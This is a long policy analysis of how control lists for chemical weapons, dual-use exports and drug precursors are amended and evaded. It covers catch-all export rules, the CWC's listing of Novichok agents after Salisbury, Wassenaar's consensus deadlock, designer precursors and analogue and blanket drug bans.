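The CWC treats a toxic chemical as a weapon unless its holder has a permitted purpose, but export controls treat an unlisted machine tool as an ordinary product until something links it to a forbidden use. Even then, the exporter usually only has to apply for a licence, which the government may grant.

In the European Union, the main catch-all is Article 4 of Regulation 2021/821, the EU's law on dual-use exports. It applies to items that are not on the EU's common control list but "are or may be intended" for any of these uses:

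- chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or missiles that can deliver them
- a military end use in a country under an arms embargo, such as building the item into a weapon or using it in an arms factory
- parts for military goods that someone has already exported from the EU illegally

The exporter's duty depends on what the exporter knows. If the national authority has informed the exporter of such a use, the exporter needs a licence. If the exporter is itself aware of the use, it must tell the authority, which decides whether to require a licence. Member states may also pass laws that require a licence when the exporter has only grounds for suspicion. The same sale, with the same doubts about the customer, can therefore need a licence in one member state but not in another.

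Article 5, new in 2021, extends the method to unlisted cyber-surveillance products that the buyer may use for internal repression or for serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law. This avoids the difficulty the Wassenaar members had with intrusion software, because it may be easier to find out that a particular police force spies on dissidents than to define a spying tool by what it does.

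Article 9 lets a member state control items that are not on the common list for reasons of public security or human rights. The Netherlands used this power in 2023 for certain chip-making machines. Article 10 lets other member states require a licence for items on a published national list, but only after the authority has informed the exporter that the items may be for a use of concern, so one country's list does not automatically apply across the Union.

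### US end-use rules and letters to individual companies

The United States introduced its modern catch-all rules in the early 1990s under the Enhanced Proliferation Control Initiative. They are now in Part 744 of the Export Administration Regulations. An exporter needs a licence to send an item, even one in the unlisted EAR99 class, if it knows the buyer will use the item in certain nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons activities. Other sections cover military and military-intelligence uses in named countries, as well as some work on supercomputers and advanced chips.

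"Knowledge" in these rules includes awareness of a high probability that something is true, and officials may infer that awareness from a person's deliberate avoidance of the facts. An exporter therefore cannot protect itself by declining to ask questions. The regulations list "red flags" that should prompt further checks, such as a product that does not fit the customer's line of business or a customer who turns down routine installation and training.

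The government can also require a licence regardless of what the exporter knew. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) may inform a company that it needs a licence for a particular item, buyer or destination because the risk of misuse is unacceptable. Exporters call this an "is informed" letter. It takes effect without a new list entry or a period for public comment. Officials may give the notice by telephone if they confirm it in writing within two working days. An exporter that already knew about a forbidden use cannot use the lack of a letter as a defence.

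In May 2025 BIS sent such letters to several makers of chip-design software, telling them they now needed a licence to sell to China. One of them, Synopsys, disclosed its letter on 29 May and suspended its financial forecasts. On 2 July it received another letter withdrawing the restriction. Amending the control list usually takes far longer than these five weeks. The AI chip maker Nvidia has received similar letters. The European Commission has a comparable power to designate a single AI model for stricter duties.

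A letter binds only the company that receives it, so rivals may keep selling a similar product until they get letters too or BIS publishes a general rule. Letters are usually confidential, and the public tends to learn of them when a publicly traded company has to warn its investors. A small private firm may never disclose one.

### What it costs to control by purpose

To prove that an exporter ignored a control list, a prosecutor must show what was shipped and that there was no licence. Under a catch-all, the prosecutor must also show what the exporter knew about someone else's plans, often in a foreign country. The best evidence is usually inside the company. In July 2025 Cadence, another maker of chip-design software, agreed to plead guilty and pay more than $140 million over sales to a Chinese military university that was buying under another name. The US Justice Department said that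 some employees in China knew who the real customer was and hid it from colleagues, including compliance staff. Without such internal evidence, it is difficult to tell a dishonest exporter from one whose customer lied to it. The CWC's condition on types and quantities helps with this problem, but catch-all export rules have no real equivalent.

These rules create uncertainty for honest companies, which cannot finish their checks by looking up a product code because the answer depends on the customer and may change after the contract is signed. A large manufacturer can pay staff to research its buyers, but a small one may have little more to go on than the customer's website and a signed promise, and may turn down lawful business to be safe. Exporters in the EU can ask their national authority about a planned sale, but they may lose the order while they wait.

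Customs officers also have less information to go on. They can compare shipping papers with a list, but the papers for an unlisted pump look the same whether it is going to a dairy or a weapons plant. Enforcement therefore relies heavily on intelligence about buyers, and some governments have much more of it than others. EU rules on sharing information are meant to narrow this gap. A member state that imposes a catch-all requirement should share the details with the others where appropriate, and a state considering an essentially identical sale must first consult any member that has refused one. It can still approve the sale but must explain its decision to the others.

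Governments have reduced the uncertainty by turning parts of their catch-alls back into lists. The US Entity List names companies and institutions to which exports of some or all items, including unlisted ones, need a licence, so an exporter can look up the buyer instead of guessing at its plans. The US rule on military end use also relies on a list for China. As of 2025, it covered only the items in a published supplement for China, but every item under US export jurisdiction bound for Russia or Belarus.

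## How control lists are amended and how long it takes

How quickly governments can update a control list depends largely on whether a single government can block a change. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) can outvote a lone objector, though the objection may delay the change by most of a year. Changes to the Wassenaar Arrangement's lists need every member's agreement, and since 2022 some members have stopped waiting for it and written new controls into their own laws.

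### The short route in Article XV

The main text of the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) is very difficult to amend. Under the convention's *Article XV Amendments*, a third of the members (65 of 193) must first support holding a special conference. A majority of all members (97) must then vote for the amendment with none voting against, and every state that voted for it must ratify it.

The drafters expected the schedules to need changing more often, so they gave them a shorter route:

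1. A member state sends its proposal and supporting information to the Director-General of the OPCW, who passes them to all the other members. Any member may add information.
2. The Director-General has 60 days to evaluate what the change would mean for the treaty and its operation.
3. The Executive Council has 90 days to recommend that the members adopt or reject the proposal. The two periods overlap, so the Council may have only a month with the evaluation in hand.
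4. Members have 90 days to object to the recommendation. If none does, it becomes the decision.
5. If any member objects, the Conference of the States Parties, the meeting of all the members, decides at its next session.
6. The Director-General notifies the members of an approved change, which takes effect 180 days later unless the Council recommends or the Conference chooses a different period.

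A proposal that nobody opposes can therefore take effect in about a year. Members that stay silent count as consenting, which matters because many governments have no view on a particular chemical. The change binds every member, including any that objected, and no parliament has to ratify it first.

A state that objects to a new listing can also be outvoted. The Conference tries to reach consensus on matters of substance, but if it is still divided after 24 hours, it can decide by a two-thirds majority of those voting. It used this power to pass a disputed budget in November 2019, the same week it changed the schedules. The OPCW's *Report of the Twenty-Fourth Session of the Conference of the States Parties* (2019) records 106 votes in favour, 19 against, including Russia and China, and 17 abstentions.

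### Early reports without proof

The schedules went unchanged for more than two decades, although reports of the Novichoks, a new class of Soviet nerve agents, had been published since at least the 1990s. A former Soviet scientist later described the agents in a book. The OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board, a panel of independent experts, discussed them in 2011 while preparing for the treaty's 2013 review conference. According to Kelle, the published accounts contradicted one another and nobody could check them against experimental data.

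In the OPCW's *Report of the Scientific Advisory Board on Developments in Science and Technology* (2013), the Board's chair said the Board had "insufficient information to comment on the existence or properties" of the Novichoks. Some observers had proposed reviewing or amending the schedules, but the Board made no specific recommendation to do so. It also pointed out that the treaty's general definition already covered unlisted weapons.

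The chair did warn that OPCW inspectors might be unable to detect unscheduled chemicals if their reference database contained only scheduled ones. Inspectors identify chemicals by comparing samples with this database. The Board recommended preparing for a case in which there was evidence of a chemical attack but no scheduled chemical could be found, and such a case arose five years later.

A government that knew more had reasons to keep quiet. A proposal to list a chemical goes to every member state, and its text may become public. Stewart (2019) complained in *Statement by Nicola Stewart, Deputy Permanent Representative of the United Kingdom* that unprotected papers about the proposed listings were spreading knowledge of the nerve agent. Listing a little-known weapon can draw attention to it, a risk that doesn't arise with an ordinary machine tool.

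### From Salisbury to a formal proposal

On 4 March 2018 a nerve agent poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury. Britain told the Executive Council that Russia was "highly likely" to be implicated, either deliberately or because it had lost control of its materials. Russia rejected the accusation. An OPCW team took its own samples, and in April the organisation confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical, which was not on any schedule. A second exposure to the chemical, in nearby Amesbury on 30 June, led to a death.

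Guatemala raised the possibility of using Article XV on 4 April, a month after the attack. Two weeks later Russia itself suggested that the Director-General draft changes to the schedules. But as Kelle points out, both countries overlooked the need for a member state to make a formal proposal, since the OPCW's staff could not start the process themselves.

In May the Director-General asked the Scientific Advisory Board for advice and the member states for information. Russia was the only state to acknowledge publicly that it had replied. Its ambassador described a submission of more than 300 pages that listed several hundred compounds from the scientific literature (Shulgin, 2019, *Statement by H.E. Ambassador A. V. Shulgin*). Kelle describes the submission as copies of papers and patents that had featured in political statements suggesting that Western states might have invented the Novichoks.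 He says the documents could not support that claim.

The Board reported in early July. It still could not verify the published accounts, but it found no commercial use for any of the chemical families it reviewed and recommended that members consider changing the schedules. The open scientific evidence had hardly improved since 2011, and the main difference was that someone had now used one of these agents and the OPCW had confirmed its identity.

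On 16 October 2018, the United States, Canada and the Netherlands jointly proposed adding two families of chemicals to Schedule 1. By then 226 days had passed since the attack, over a quarter of the total delay, and none of the treaty's time limits had started.

### Two rival proposals

The Director-General delivered the evaluation of the joint proposal on the 59th of the 60 days allowed. The Council met on the last possible day, 14 January 2019. The Dutch ambassador called the chemicals a "clear and present danger" and urged members to act quickly (van den IJssel, 2019, *Statement by H.E. Ambassador Paul van den IJssel*). The Council agreed by consensus to recommend adoption. Russia dissociated itself from the decision but did not block it.

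Russia had submitted its own package of five groups of chemicals at the end of November 2018. The first two groups overlapped with the joint Western proposal. Shulgin argued that the Western proposal was politically motivated and too limited, and wanted the Council to consider both proposals together. The OPCW refused on procedural grounds.

The fifth Russian group was the most contentious because the OPCW's staff concluded that it did not meet the criteria for Schedule 1. Stewart said Britain could support the other four groups, but not a package that included the fifth, because industry needed members to apply the criteria "correctly and consistently". The package failed in a Council vote on 25 February, which under the procedure counted as a recommendation to reject it.

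On 9 April, five days before the deadline, Russia objected to the recommendation to adopt the joint proposal, and Burundi objected to the recommendation to reject the Russian one. Both proposals therefore had to go to the Conference in November.

The four proposing states negotiated in the months in between, and the OPCW's staff took part. On 24 September Russia submitted a new version without the fifth group. According to McLeish's SIPRI yearbook chapter, *Chemical arms control and disarmament*, this allowed many states to support both proposals. The states could not agree on a merged text, so on 27 November the Conference adopted both proposals by consensus, with one stroke of the gavel according to Kelle. The dispute over the budget soon followed.

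| Date | Step | Days since the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March 2018 | Attack in Salisbury | 0 |
| 16 October 2018 | Joint proposal submitted | 226 |
| 14 January 2019 | Council recommends adopting the joint proposal | 316 |
| 25 February 2019 | Council does not adopt the Russian package | 358 |
| 9 April 2019 | Russia and Burundi object | 401 |
| 27 November 2019 | Conference adopts both proposals | 633 |
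| 10 December 2019 | Director-General notifies members | 646 |
| 7 June 2020 | New entries take effect | 826 |

Kelle gives 20 June 2020 as the date the entries took effect, but the OPCW's guidance gives 7 June, which is 180 days after the notification.

The joint proposal took 600 days from submission to taking effect. The Council took 90 days, and Russia objected 85 days later. The longest stage was the 232-day wait for the Conference. Notification then took 13 days, and the final notice period lasted 180 days, which the members could have shortened but did not.

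If nobody had objected, the joint proposal could have taken effect around 11 October 2019, about eight months sooner. The delay had some benefit. The Russian proposal added one chemical and one family of chemicals that the joint proposal did not cover, and even Britain had supported listing them. The delay also meant that Russia joined the consensus on listing the nerve agent that Britain accused it of using. But Russia could have dropped the fifth group in February and obtained most of this without objecting.

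### A broad family or a short list

The two proposals targeted some of the same chemicals, but the joint proposal was far broader. Kelle estimates that its two families contain about 300 billion theoretically possible chemicals, even when some kinds of variation are left out. Most of these will never be made. The final version of the matching Russian groups covered seven chemicals.

Shulgin argued that the broad approach went beyond the evidence. The joint proposal gave one example for each family, and Russia could find no scientific literature on them. Shulgin called them "abstract chemicals" that might not exist or might not be toxic, and objected that the OPCW planned to obtain registry numbers for substances nobody had made. A family this large may well include members with fairly low toxicity. In Russia's view, listing them disregards the Schedule 1 guideline that a chemical should be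 toxic enough to use as a weapon.

The guideline on close relatives of Schedule 1 chemicals does not require full testing, which partly answers this objection. The broad approach was also practical, because the OPCW's staff had confirmed that neither family had any known permitted use, so including some harmless members would have almost no effect on industry. The same method would be much harder to defend for a family that contained a common solvent or medicine.

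Stewart objected that the short list risked "creating loopholes" by leaving out close and highly toxic relatives of the Salisbury agent. A short list is easier to check and to justify chemical by chemical, but a weapons maker can read from it exactly which chemicals to avoid. Russia complained that the joint proposal covered too few families. Both criticisms can be right, because an entry can cover one family very broadly and still miss another. Kelle notes that academic researchers questioned the coverage of both proposals. The agent that poisoned Alexei Navalny in August 2020 was outside all the new entries.

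The Conference adopted both approaches. The narrow Russian entries that overlapped with the broad families added nothing to what was controlled, but they gave governments concrete examples to work with.

### After the entry takes effect

In the OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General in Response to the Adoption of Two Decisions* (2019), the Director-General told the Conference that members did not need to ratify the changes. But companies are bound by national law, and the OPCW reminded governments in its guidance that they would have to review theirs. The Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling* (2021) gives 5 February 2021 as the date the changes took effect for Canada, one of the three states behind the joint proposal. That is almost eight months after the date Article XV sets for every member.

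The OPCW's laboratories also needed time. Kelle reports that the Executive Council approved reference data on the new chemicals for the organisation's database in March 2021 and March 2022. The first approval came nine months after the entries took effect and three years after the attack. Without such data, inspectors may be legally required to look for a chemical but have no standard result to compare a sample with.

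The extra work was otherwise modest. When the Council considered the Russian package, the OPCW (2019) did not expect a significant increase in inspections and thought it could cover the necessary training with existing resources. Very few laboratories have a lawful reason to make these chemicals.

The general purpose criterion already banned the Salisbury agent as a weapon, so the 826-day delay in listing it affected only the routine checks. A similar delay matters more in most export-control systems, which have no such ban covering unlisted items.

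### Wassenaar's consensus rule

The Wassenaar Arrangement has a faster timetable than the CWC on paper. Its members review the control lists every year. Government experts discuss proposals over several months, and a plenary in Vienna, normally in December, adopts those that all members accept. Each government then puts the changes into its own law, which may take a few months or, as with the American rule on intrusion software, almost eight years.

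Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement cannot settle a disagreement among experts by voting. Any one of the 42 members can block a proposal indefinitely without giving a public reason. CWC members can put a disputed listing to a vote, as can the UN commission that lists drug precursors. Requiring consensus makes some sense for an agreement that is not legally binding, because a government that lost a vote could decline to apply the new control. It also encourages members to settle the technical wording before they adopt it. However, it works badly when a member is a target of the others' export controls.

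Russia has belonged to the Arrangement since it began in 1996. After the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the United States, the European Union, Britain, Japan and others imposed broad restrictions on exports to Russia, but they still needed Russia's agreement to add anything to the common list. The Arrangement's founding documents contain no procedure for expelling a member.

The members still agreed on some changes in December 2022 and December 2023, mostly minor ones. They could not agree on several proposals for newer technologies, including quantum computers and advanced chip-making equipment. In a January 2024 white paper, the European Commission said that certain members were blocking new controls, and Western officials have generally blamed Russia. The discussions are confidential, so outsiders rely largely on the accounts of governments that wanted the controls.

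The failure harms even a government that acts alone. If one country restricts a machine and another does not, the buyer goes to the second country, and the first has hurt its own manufacturers for little benefit. A common list is meant to prevent this.

### Matching national lists

In 2023 a group of like-minded governments began to adopt similar controls separately. Japan and the Netherlands restricted advanced chip-making equipment that summer, after talks with the United States. Spain added quantum computers and other technologies to a national list that year. France followed with controls on quantum computers in March 2024, Britain with a wider set in April and Canada with its own in July.

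The entries are very similar. Several control quantum computers starting at 34 qubits, the basic units these machines use to store information, and also set a limit on error rates. Governments that had discussed the same technology in Vienna could put similar wording into national law without a Wassenaar decision.

The United States joined them in September 2024 with new controls on quantum computers, chip-making equipment, some advanced chip technology and machines for printing metal parts. The Commerce Department also created a licence exception, Implemented Export Controls, that lets exporters send some of these items without a licence to countries that have adopted equivalent controls. A government that adopts equivalent controls therefore gets easier trade, which is a stronger incentive than the Wassenaar Arrangement can offer.

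The European Union is a single market, but its member states were adopting separate control lists, so a machine that needed a licence to leave Spain might not need one to leave a neighbouring country. In a white paper, the Commission warned about these differences and proposed common EU controls on items that the international regimes had failed to adopt because of obstruction.

In September 2025 the European Commission adopted an update to the EU's common control list that included quantum computers, chip-making equipment and other items on which the Wassenaar members had not reached consensus. The update took effect in all 27 member states on 15 November 2025. The Commission's power to amend the list rests on commitments that member states have accepted in the international regimes, and the Commission had usually waited for those regimes to decide first.

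National lists are faster to amend but leave gaps. A Wassenaar member outside the like-minded group has made no commitment to control the new items, and the Wassenaar rule on undercutting does not apply to items that are only on national lists. Countries outside the Arrangement that base their controls on its list, such as Israel, have no new entry to copy. Exporters also have to compare national texts that may differ in small but important details, and governments must realign those texts whenever one changes.

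Governments that largely agree can still reach consensus quickly. The Australia Group, which coordinates export controls on materials for chemical and biological weapons, also decides by consensus, but Russia is not a member. In February 2020 the group added 24 precursor chemicals to its list without waiting for its annual meeting. The United States put the change into force that June, less than four months later.

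## Replacing listed drug chemicals with unlisted ones

A control list works only if the people it targets need the items on it. Drug manufacturers often have a choice of chemicals, and since about 2010 many have switched to an unlisted one when governments restricted the one they were using. A designer precursor is an unlisted chemical that is made to replace a controlled drug precursor and has little or no lawful use. Officials keep using the term after a chemical is listed. According to the European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2025), designer precursors made up about 90 per cent of the key drug precursors that authorities in the European Union seized in 2023.

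The shift to unlisted chemicals partly reflects the success of the older controls. The International Narcotics Control Board (INCB) wrote in *Precursors and chemicals frequently used in the illicit manufacture of narcotic drugs* (2022) that the 1988 convention had been "very effective in limiting international diversion of controlled precursors". If traffickers could still easily divert ordinary chemicals from lawful trade, they would have little reason to pay someone to make a substitute.

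### The listing procedure

Any party to the 1988 convention can propose a listing, and so can INCB. A guide from the UN Office on Drugs and Crime, UNODC's *Scheduling Procedures under the International Drug Control Conventions* (2020), describes the steps:

1. The UN Secretary-General sends the proposal to all the parties, which may comment and add information.
2. INCB assesses the chemical. It considers how much lawful industry uses it, how easily industry and drug makers could each use something else, whether drug makers use it frequently, and whether the resulting drugs do enough harm to justify international action.
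3. The Commission on Narcotic Drugs (CND), a UN body of 53 member states, votes. At least 36 must vote in favour, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against.
4. The Secretary-General notifies governments of the decision, which takes effect 180 days later. Any party may ask the UN's Economic and Social Council to review it.

As under the CWC, no single government can block a listing, and an uncontroversial one takes about a year. The United States proposed listing three fentanyl precursors in October 2021. Control began about 13 months later, on 23 November 2022 (INCB, *Red List*, 2025). INCB had named all three in a published report in March 2022, so anyone using them had at least eight months' warning.

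The 1961 and 1971 conventions, which cover finished drugs, let governments apply provisional controls while they consider a new substance. UNODC describes no such step for precursors.

Even after the 180 days, a listing has little effect in a country that has not changed its own law. In an INCB survey of 62 governments in 2021, most said they applied CND decisions between 6 and 15 months after the UN notified them. Fourteen had yet to control at least one of the chemicals added since 2017 to Table I, the stricter of the convention's two lists. One listing took effect in November 2019, but the United States did not apply it until June 2021, and China, which has the world's largest chemical industry, did not apply it until September 2021.

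Customs codes take even longer to update. Two fentanyl precursors came under international control in October 2017 but did not get their own codes in the worldwide customs classification until January 2022. Until a chemical has its own code, it shares one with many unrelated products, so no one can tell from trade statistics how much of it is crossing borders.

### Successive replacements for one chemical

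The best-documented sequence of replacements involves BMK, a fragrance and flavouring ingredient that is also a key precursor of amphetamine. The European Union has controlled BMK since the 1990s. Traffickers turned to APAAN, a designer precursor, and seizures of APAAN dropped sharply after the EU listed it in late 2013. By 2018 traffickers were using another designer precursor, APAA.

On 19 March 2019 the CND voted to add APAA and two designer precursors of ecstasy to Table I. The UN Information Service (2019) reported INCB's finding that the three had "no known legitimate uses beyond limited research and analytical purposes", and noted that trafficking in them had been known "for many years". The UN did not formally notify governments until late May, so control began on 19 November, eight months after the vote.

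The European Commission writes that traffickers anticipated the listing of APAA and quickly moved to a third chemical, MAPA. This time the CND acted quickly, and MAPA came under international control on 3 November 2020, less than a year after APAA. Governments still seized more than 30 tonnes of MAPA in 2020. Seizures fell after the listing, but by then traffickers were preparing further replacements. The EU listed one of these in 2022 and another in 2023.

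INCB found the same pattern in reports that governments had shared between 2012 and 2021. After each designer precursor was listed, the number of incidents involving it dropped significantly and unlisted alternatives appeared. In some cases the drop came soon after the listing process began, long before the controls took effect.

EU seizure figures show how short the benefit could be. They cover the key precursors of all drugs, not only amphetamine.

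| Year | Designer precursors seized (tonnes) | Traditional precursors seized (tonnes) | EU listings in the BMK sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 53.4 | 37.3 | APAAN, at the end of the year |
| 2015 | 7.2 | 8.9 | None |
| 2018 | 70.3 | 10.7 | None |
| 2021 | 16.6 | 7.3 | APAA, MAPA and two others the year before |
| 2023 | 131.1 | 14.2 | One in 2022 and one in 2023 |

Designer precursor seizures stayed below 17 tonnes a year for three years after the first listing. After the 2020 listings they stayed that low for only about a year, and by 2023 they had reached almost eight times the 2021 figure. INCB warns that seizures depend on police effort as well as on how much there is to find, and the pandemic disrupted both trafficking and policing in 2020 and 2021. Even so, the recovery after each fall is hard to explain unless traffickers were finding replacements.

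INCB concluded that listing individual chemicals "is often reactive in nature" and cannot always keep pace. It also warned that governments could end up with long lists of chemicals that lawful industry hardly uses. But it still considered adding priority chemicals to the tables the most effective way to get governments everywhere to act. Listing a chemical does remove it from much of the trade, and without a listing, a country may have no legal ground for stopping a shipment that its neighbour considers dangerous.

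### Twelve years from first report to control

The EU also listed two other chemicals in 2020, including BMK glycidic acid, another designer precursor of amphetamine. INCB has records of trafficking in it from as early as 2012, according to CND Blog's *Item 5. Implementation of the international drug control treaties (Tuesday morning)*, a civil-society record of the CND's meetings. International control began about 12 years later, on 3 December 2024.

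The formal procedure accounts for only a small part of this 12-year delay, most of which came before the CND voted on the chemical on 19 March 2024. The 259 days from the vote to the start of control were roughly 6 per cent of the total. Counting back 180 days from the start of control puts the UN's notification to governments at 6 June, 79 days after the vote, compared with 13 days for the CWC's nerve agent listings.

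INCB could have proposed the listing itself at any time. But one of its criteria is whether illicit drug makers use a chemical frequently, and evidence of frequent use takes time to accumulate. INCB told the CND that incidents had increased in number and size since late 2022. The criterion helps protect lawful trade from hasty listings, but when a chemical has no lawful trade, it mostly gives traffickers more time.

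The delay also weakened the controls of governments that had acted earlier. The European Commission notes that BMK glycidic acid remained "highly available" in Europe after the EU listed it, because it was not listed internationally. A supplier abroad could still make it lawfully and ship it under a false description. INCB's report for 2024, *Precursors, Chemicals and Equipment Frequently Used in the Illicit Manufacture* (2025), reports seizures of almost 56 tonnes of the chemical and its close relatives, enough to make about 15 tonnes of amphetamine or methamphetamine.

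### Listing chemicals before traffickers use them

In March 2022 the CND adopted Resolution 65/3, which called for stronger action on designer precursors. INCB first applied it to a listing in 2024, when it recommended adding two fentanyl precursors and 16 designer precursors: BMK glycidic acid, eight of its close relatives, and seven relatives of a listed ecstasy precursor. Twelve of the 16 had never appeared in a reported seizure. INCB argued that traffickers could easily substitute them for the ones already in circulation, and that control would not harm industry because they had no lawful trade.

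The CND approved the relatives even though, according to the European Commission, most of them "did not meet the convention's requirement for evidence of use" in making drugs. It voted on each chemical separately, and CND Blog records repeated votes of 50 to none, with the United States, China and Russia on the same side. Agreement was probably easier because the chemicals, like the nerve agents, had no lawful uses, so no government had an industry to protect.

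The decision increased the number of internationally controlled precursors from 33 to 51. The official tables (United Nations, 2024) name each related chemical in footnotes as a "selected" relative of its parent chemical. Naming each chemical makes the entries easy to check, but they are not family listings like those in the CWC. They cover a set of likely next substitutes but not every possible relative.

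The CND has not repeated the exercise on the same scale. INCB's proposal for the March 2025 session only moved an already controlled ecstasy precursor from the main part of Table I into a footnote with related chemicals. The session's other listings were finished drugs, including four nitazenes, a family of synthetic opioids that can be stronger than fentanyl. In March 2026 the CND added two more nitazenes and a synthetic cannabinoid, according to UNODC's *Three NPS placed under international control at the 69th Session* (2026).

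The 2026 decisions took effect at different times because they fell under different treaties. The nitazenes fall under the 1961 convention, so their controls took effect on 29 May, the day the UN notified governments. The cannabinoid falls under the 1971 convention, which has the same 180-day wait as the precursor treaty, so it came under control on 25 November, according to the dates in UNODC's *CND decisions on international control of two nitazenes enters into force* (2026).

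Drug makers still have plenty of chemicals to choose from. In the year to November 2024, governments reported 147 different chemicals through INCB's incident-sharing system, and only 18 of them were under international control. The total includes cutting agents and ordinary industrial chemicals, so the other 129 are not all new designer precursors, but the figures give some idea of how much of the trade takes place outside the international control tables.

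A listing can still have a large effect when a chemical travels through declared trade. In its annual report for 2025, INCB described how its pre-export notice system helped authorities stop three tonnes of a fentanyl precursor that the CND had listed in 2024. The United Nations' *UN drug alert stops shipment* puts the potential yield at up to 1.6 billion lethal doses. The pre-export notices that come with Table I status are less useful against designer precursors, which traffickers often send under false labels and from fictitious companies.

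### Watch lists, catch-alls and family listings for precursors

INCB also keeps a surveillance list of unlisted chemicals that authorities and companies should watch. It also covers common relatives of those chemicals, but it creates no legal duties. Mexico started a similar national list of 15 chemicals in 2021, hoping to monitor trade without burdening lawful industry. In the EU, national authorities share the voluntary monitoring list only with companies they trust, so a firm that handles only unlisted chemicals may never see it.

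EU precursor law has a catch-all clause for unlisted chemicals, and the European Commission judges that it has not worked well. The clause allows but does not require member states to give their authorities powers over suspicious transactions, and only a few have done so. Officials find it hard to gather enough evidence to justify acting against an unlisted chemical. For trade with countries outside the EU, the law lets authorities stop an import or export but not seize the goods, so a smuggler can get the chemical back and try again.

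The European Commission says that adding a single chemical to the EU's own list can easily take a year, because the process includes public consultation, notice to trading partners, and two months for the European Parliament and the Council to object. It also found that criminals take less time to design a replacement. In December 2025 it proposed a regulation with quicker procedures and, as eucrim's *Fight against Drugs* reports, a ban on certain designer precursors. *Proposed EU regulation on drug precursors* (Bąkowski, 2026) reports that the proposal was still going through the legislature in June 2026. Meanwhile, the EU has kept listing chemicals individually, and its drugs agency announced controls on nine more precursors from 18 September 2026 (EUDA, 2026).

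The United States, Canada, Argentina, Mexico and China have extended some of their precursor controls to families or derivatives of listed chemicals. China's change dates only from September 2024. It is too early to tell how much the newer measures have reduced trafficking, and traffickers can still switch to a chemical outside the family.

Family controls can also affect research. Six of the 15 companies that told the European Commission's consultants about side effects of the growing trade in designer precursors said chemicals for research had become harder or more expensive to get. The sample is small, but the complaint is plausible because EU law applies much the same obligations to a few grams of a strictly controlled precursor for a laboratory as to a commercial consignment. A few grams are no use to a drug factory, so an exemption for small research quantities, like the CWC's 100-gram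 limit, would ease the burden at little risk.

### Analogue laws and the problem of vagueness

Other responses to replacement come from controls on finished drugs, where the same cycle began earlier. In the 1980s, American chemists were selling slightly altered versions of controlled drugs. Congress responded in 1986 with the Federal Analogue Act, which lets prosecutors treat an unlisted drug as if it were in Schedule I, the strictest US category. For the law to apply, the drug's chemical structure must be "substantially similar" to that of a drug in one of the two strictest categories. The drug must also have a substantially similar or greater effect, or the seller must claim or intend that it does. The law covers only substances intended for human consumption, so sellers began labelling their products as bath salts or plant food.

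The act can cover a drug without a new list entry, but it leaves much uncertainty about what is illegal because chemistry has no agreed measure of when two molecules are substantially similar. In 1992, a federal court in Colorado dismissed charges over one drug in *United States v. Forbes* because the law was unconstitutionally vague as applied to it. Expert chemists had disagreed about whether the drug was similar enough, and the judge thought an ordinary person could not be expected to know.

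Most other courts have upheld the act. In *McFadden v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court reduced the risk to people who acted innocently. It held that prosecutors must show the defendant knew either that the substance was controlled, even without knowing which law applied, or what features made it an analogue. This is fairer but makes cases harder to prove. A verdict also settles a drug's status only for that case, so the next jury may hear different experts and decide that the same substance is not an analogue.

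A drug company or university laboratory faces a milder version of the same problem. It can look up whether a drug is listed, but only a court can finally decide whether an unlisted drug is an analogue. US authorities have often used the act to prosecute sellers while they prepared to list the drug itself.

### The UK's blanket ban

From the late 2000s, British shops and websites openly sold new drugs known as "legal highs", and each time the government banned one, sellers replaced it. The Psychoactive Substances Act 2016 took a much broader approach. Since 26 May 2016, it has been an offence to produce, supply, import or export almost any substance that affects a person's mental functioning or emotional state by stimulating or depressing the central nervous system. The Act exempts alcohol, nicotine, caffeine, food, medicines and approved scientific research. Drugs that other laws already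 control stay under those laws, and possession for personal use is not an offence outside prisons.

The ban reversed the usual burden, because sellers could no longer escape it by changing a molecule, but disputes about its scope continued. In 2017 two trials of people accused of selling nitrous oxide collapsed over whether the gas was an exempt medicine. The Court of Appeal ruled later that year that it was not exempt when sold for recreation. The government's drug advisers had said in 2016 that poppers, a type of inhalant, fell outside the act because they affect the brain only indirectly. In 2018 the same court undermined that advice by ruling that indirect effects count.

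The Home Office reviewed the act in November 2018. The open trade had largely disappeared, and more than 300 retailers had closed or stopped selling the drugs. In England and Wales, the share of people aged 16 to 24 who had used a new psychoactive substance in the past year fell from 2.6 per cent in 2015/16 to 1.2 per cent in 2016/17. But street dealers had taken over much of the supply, and synthetic cannabinoid use remained a serious problem among homeless people and prisoners.

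Deaths involving new psychoactive substances, however, fell only briefly. The Office for National Statistics counted 123 in England and Wales in 2016, 61 in 2017 and 125 in 2018. The ban seems to have deterred casual buyers more than it protected the heaviest users, who were more willing to buy from a dealer.

The number of new drugs also fell. The EU's early warning system recorded 98 substances for the first time in 2015, 66 in 2016 and 51 in 2017. The British ban can explain only part of this fall, because China, a major source of these drugs, had placed 116 of them under control in October 2015, and several other European countries had adopted broad laws of their own. Around 50 new drugs a year continued to appear for several years after 2017.

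A ban based on effects does not work for precursors, because a drug precursor need not affect the mind. Its danger comes from what someone intends to make with it, so a precursor law has to refer either to the chemical itself or to that intention.

Britain also found that a broad definition can cover substances it wasn't meant to. In December 2016 it adopted a new generic definition of synthetic cannabinoids under its main drug law. Researchers complained that the definition covered many unrelated compounds used in developing medicines, which then needed the same licences as dangerous drugs. The government narrowed the definition in November 2019.

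### Fentanyl-type drugs as a class

Fentanyl is a medical painkiller that has been under international control since 1964. In the 2010s, laboratories, mostly in China, sold unlisted variants, some far stronger than fentanyl. On 6 February 2018 the US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) issued a temporary order placing all "fentanyl-related substances" in Schedule I. The order defines the class by chemical structure, so it covers variants that nobody has made yet, and prosecutors don't have to argue that a variant is similar enough to a listed drug, as they do under the analogue law. China adopted its own class-wide control on 1 May 2019, after years of listing variants individually.

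The variants became much rarer. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in 2021 that police and other agencies had encountered drugs in the class 7,058 times in 2016 and 2017, but only 787 times in 2018 and 2019, a fall of almost 90 per cent. The later period includes China's measure, so we cannot separate the effects of the two measures using these figures. Both closed the same option for chemists, and it is reasonable to think that both contributed to the fall.

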